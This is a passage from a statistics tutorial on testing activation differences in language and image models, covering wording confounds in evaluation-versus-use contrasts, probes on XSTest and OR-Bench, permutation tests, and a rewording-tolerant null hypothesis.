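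*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) uses this design for an image network, applying a signed-rank test to the differences in activation between paired real and fake images. In one comparison, it keeps only neurons that are active for both images in a pair. This discards neurons that respond to only one of the images, which could show the most interesting differences.

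Pairing prompts does not help if the two prompts in every pair differ by the same piece of text. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts around identical task text. The direction for each contrast was the difference between the two mean activations. Two directions from the same contrast but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different contrasts had an average cosine of only 0.37 (an angle of about 68°).

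With such consistent differences, a few pairs would produce a tiny p-value. But the conclusion would apply only to that wording, however many tasks were added. To draw a conclusion about evaluations, the researcher needs many wordings and should treat each wording, rather than each task, as an independent observation. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably on this kind of score would take at least nine or ten wordings, whereas studies normally use one.

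### Alarming words and several benign groups

XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, written to contain the same alarming words, so vocabulary is less likely to explain a difference between the two groups. For example, the question about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. A rejection on these prompts is therefore better evidence of a difference in meaning than a rejection on AdvBench and Alpaca.

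Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them only on types of prompt left out of training. Their AUCs were between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, which is much lower but still well above chance (0.5), so the wording alone partly predicts the label.

On the OR-Bench prompts, the same probes reached only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. A researcher can similarly check a test of means by also running it on the prompts' word counts. If the test also rejects on the word counts, vocabulary remains a possible explanation.

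The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest form eight groups with shared words. A suitable permutation test flips the sign of the mean difference within each group, much like swapping labels within templates. Eight groups allow 256 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008.

The choice of benign prompts matters as well. Tsatsos counted how many prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold:

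| Prompts | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| OR-Bench, judged toxic | 59% to 81% |
| OR-Bench, alarming but judged safe | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary Alpaca instructions | 0% to 3% |

The probes partly respond to prompts that merely sound harmful, as the second benign group shows, although they look like excellent detectors of harm when Alpaca is the only benign group. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, so scores from different data sets are also not directly comparable.

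For a test of means, the researcher can compare the flagged prompts with several benign groups and claim a difference only if every comparison rejects at level 0.05. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the claim is false, at least one null hypothesis is true, and the test of that hypothesis rejects at most 5% of the time. Comparing the benign groups with each other also shows how large a shift can arise without any harmful prompts.

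### Allowing for irrelevant rewording

Even a trivial change in wording can lead to a rejection. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered each version 168,700 times, saying yes 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other, and the p-value was practically zero. A figure caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the two versions may have differed by more than the full stops. Most users would consider the questions equivalent either way.

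Acharyya and colleagues therefore change the null hypothesis. They collect rewordings of the original question that the user considers equivalent, and estimate how often the model answers yes to each. The new question counts as different only if its rate is far enough from the rate for every rewording. Adding rewordings reduces power if the number of answers per rewording stays the same, because one of the estimates is then more likely to be close to the new question's rate by chance.

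Their test is for yes-or-no answers, but the idea also works for activations. The researcher rewords a separate set of benign prompts and measures M, the squared distance between the mean activations before and after rewording. The null hypothesis then becomes ‖δ‖² ≤ M instead of δ = 0.

Chen and Qin's statistic T, which estimates ‖δ‖², is suitable for this test. In the example with Σ = I and 50 prompts per group, the ordinary test at level 0.05 rejects when T exceeds about 6.0. If M is 4, the threshold rises to about 10.1, and the squared shift needed for 80% power rises from about 9 to about 13. Since M is an estimate, the researcher should use an upper confidence bound for it. Otherwise, an estimate that is too low could make a harmless rewording look like a real difference.
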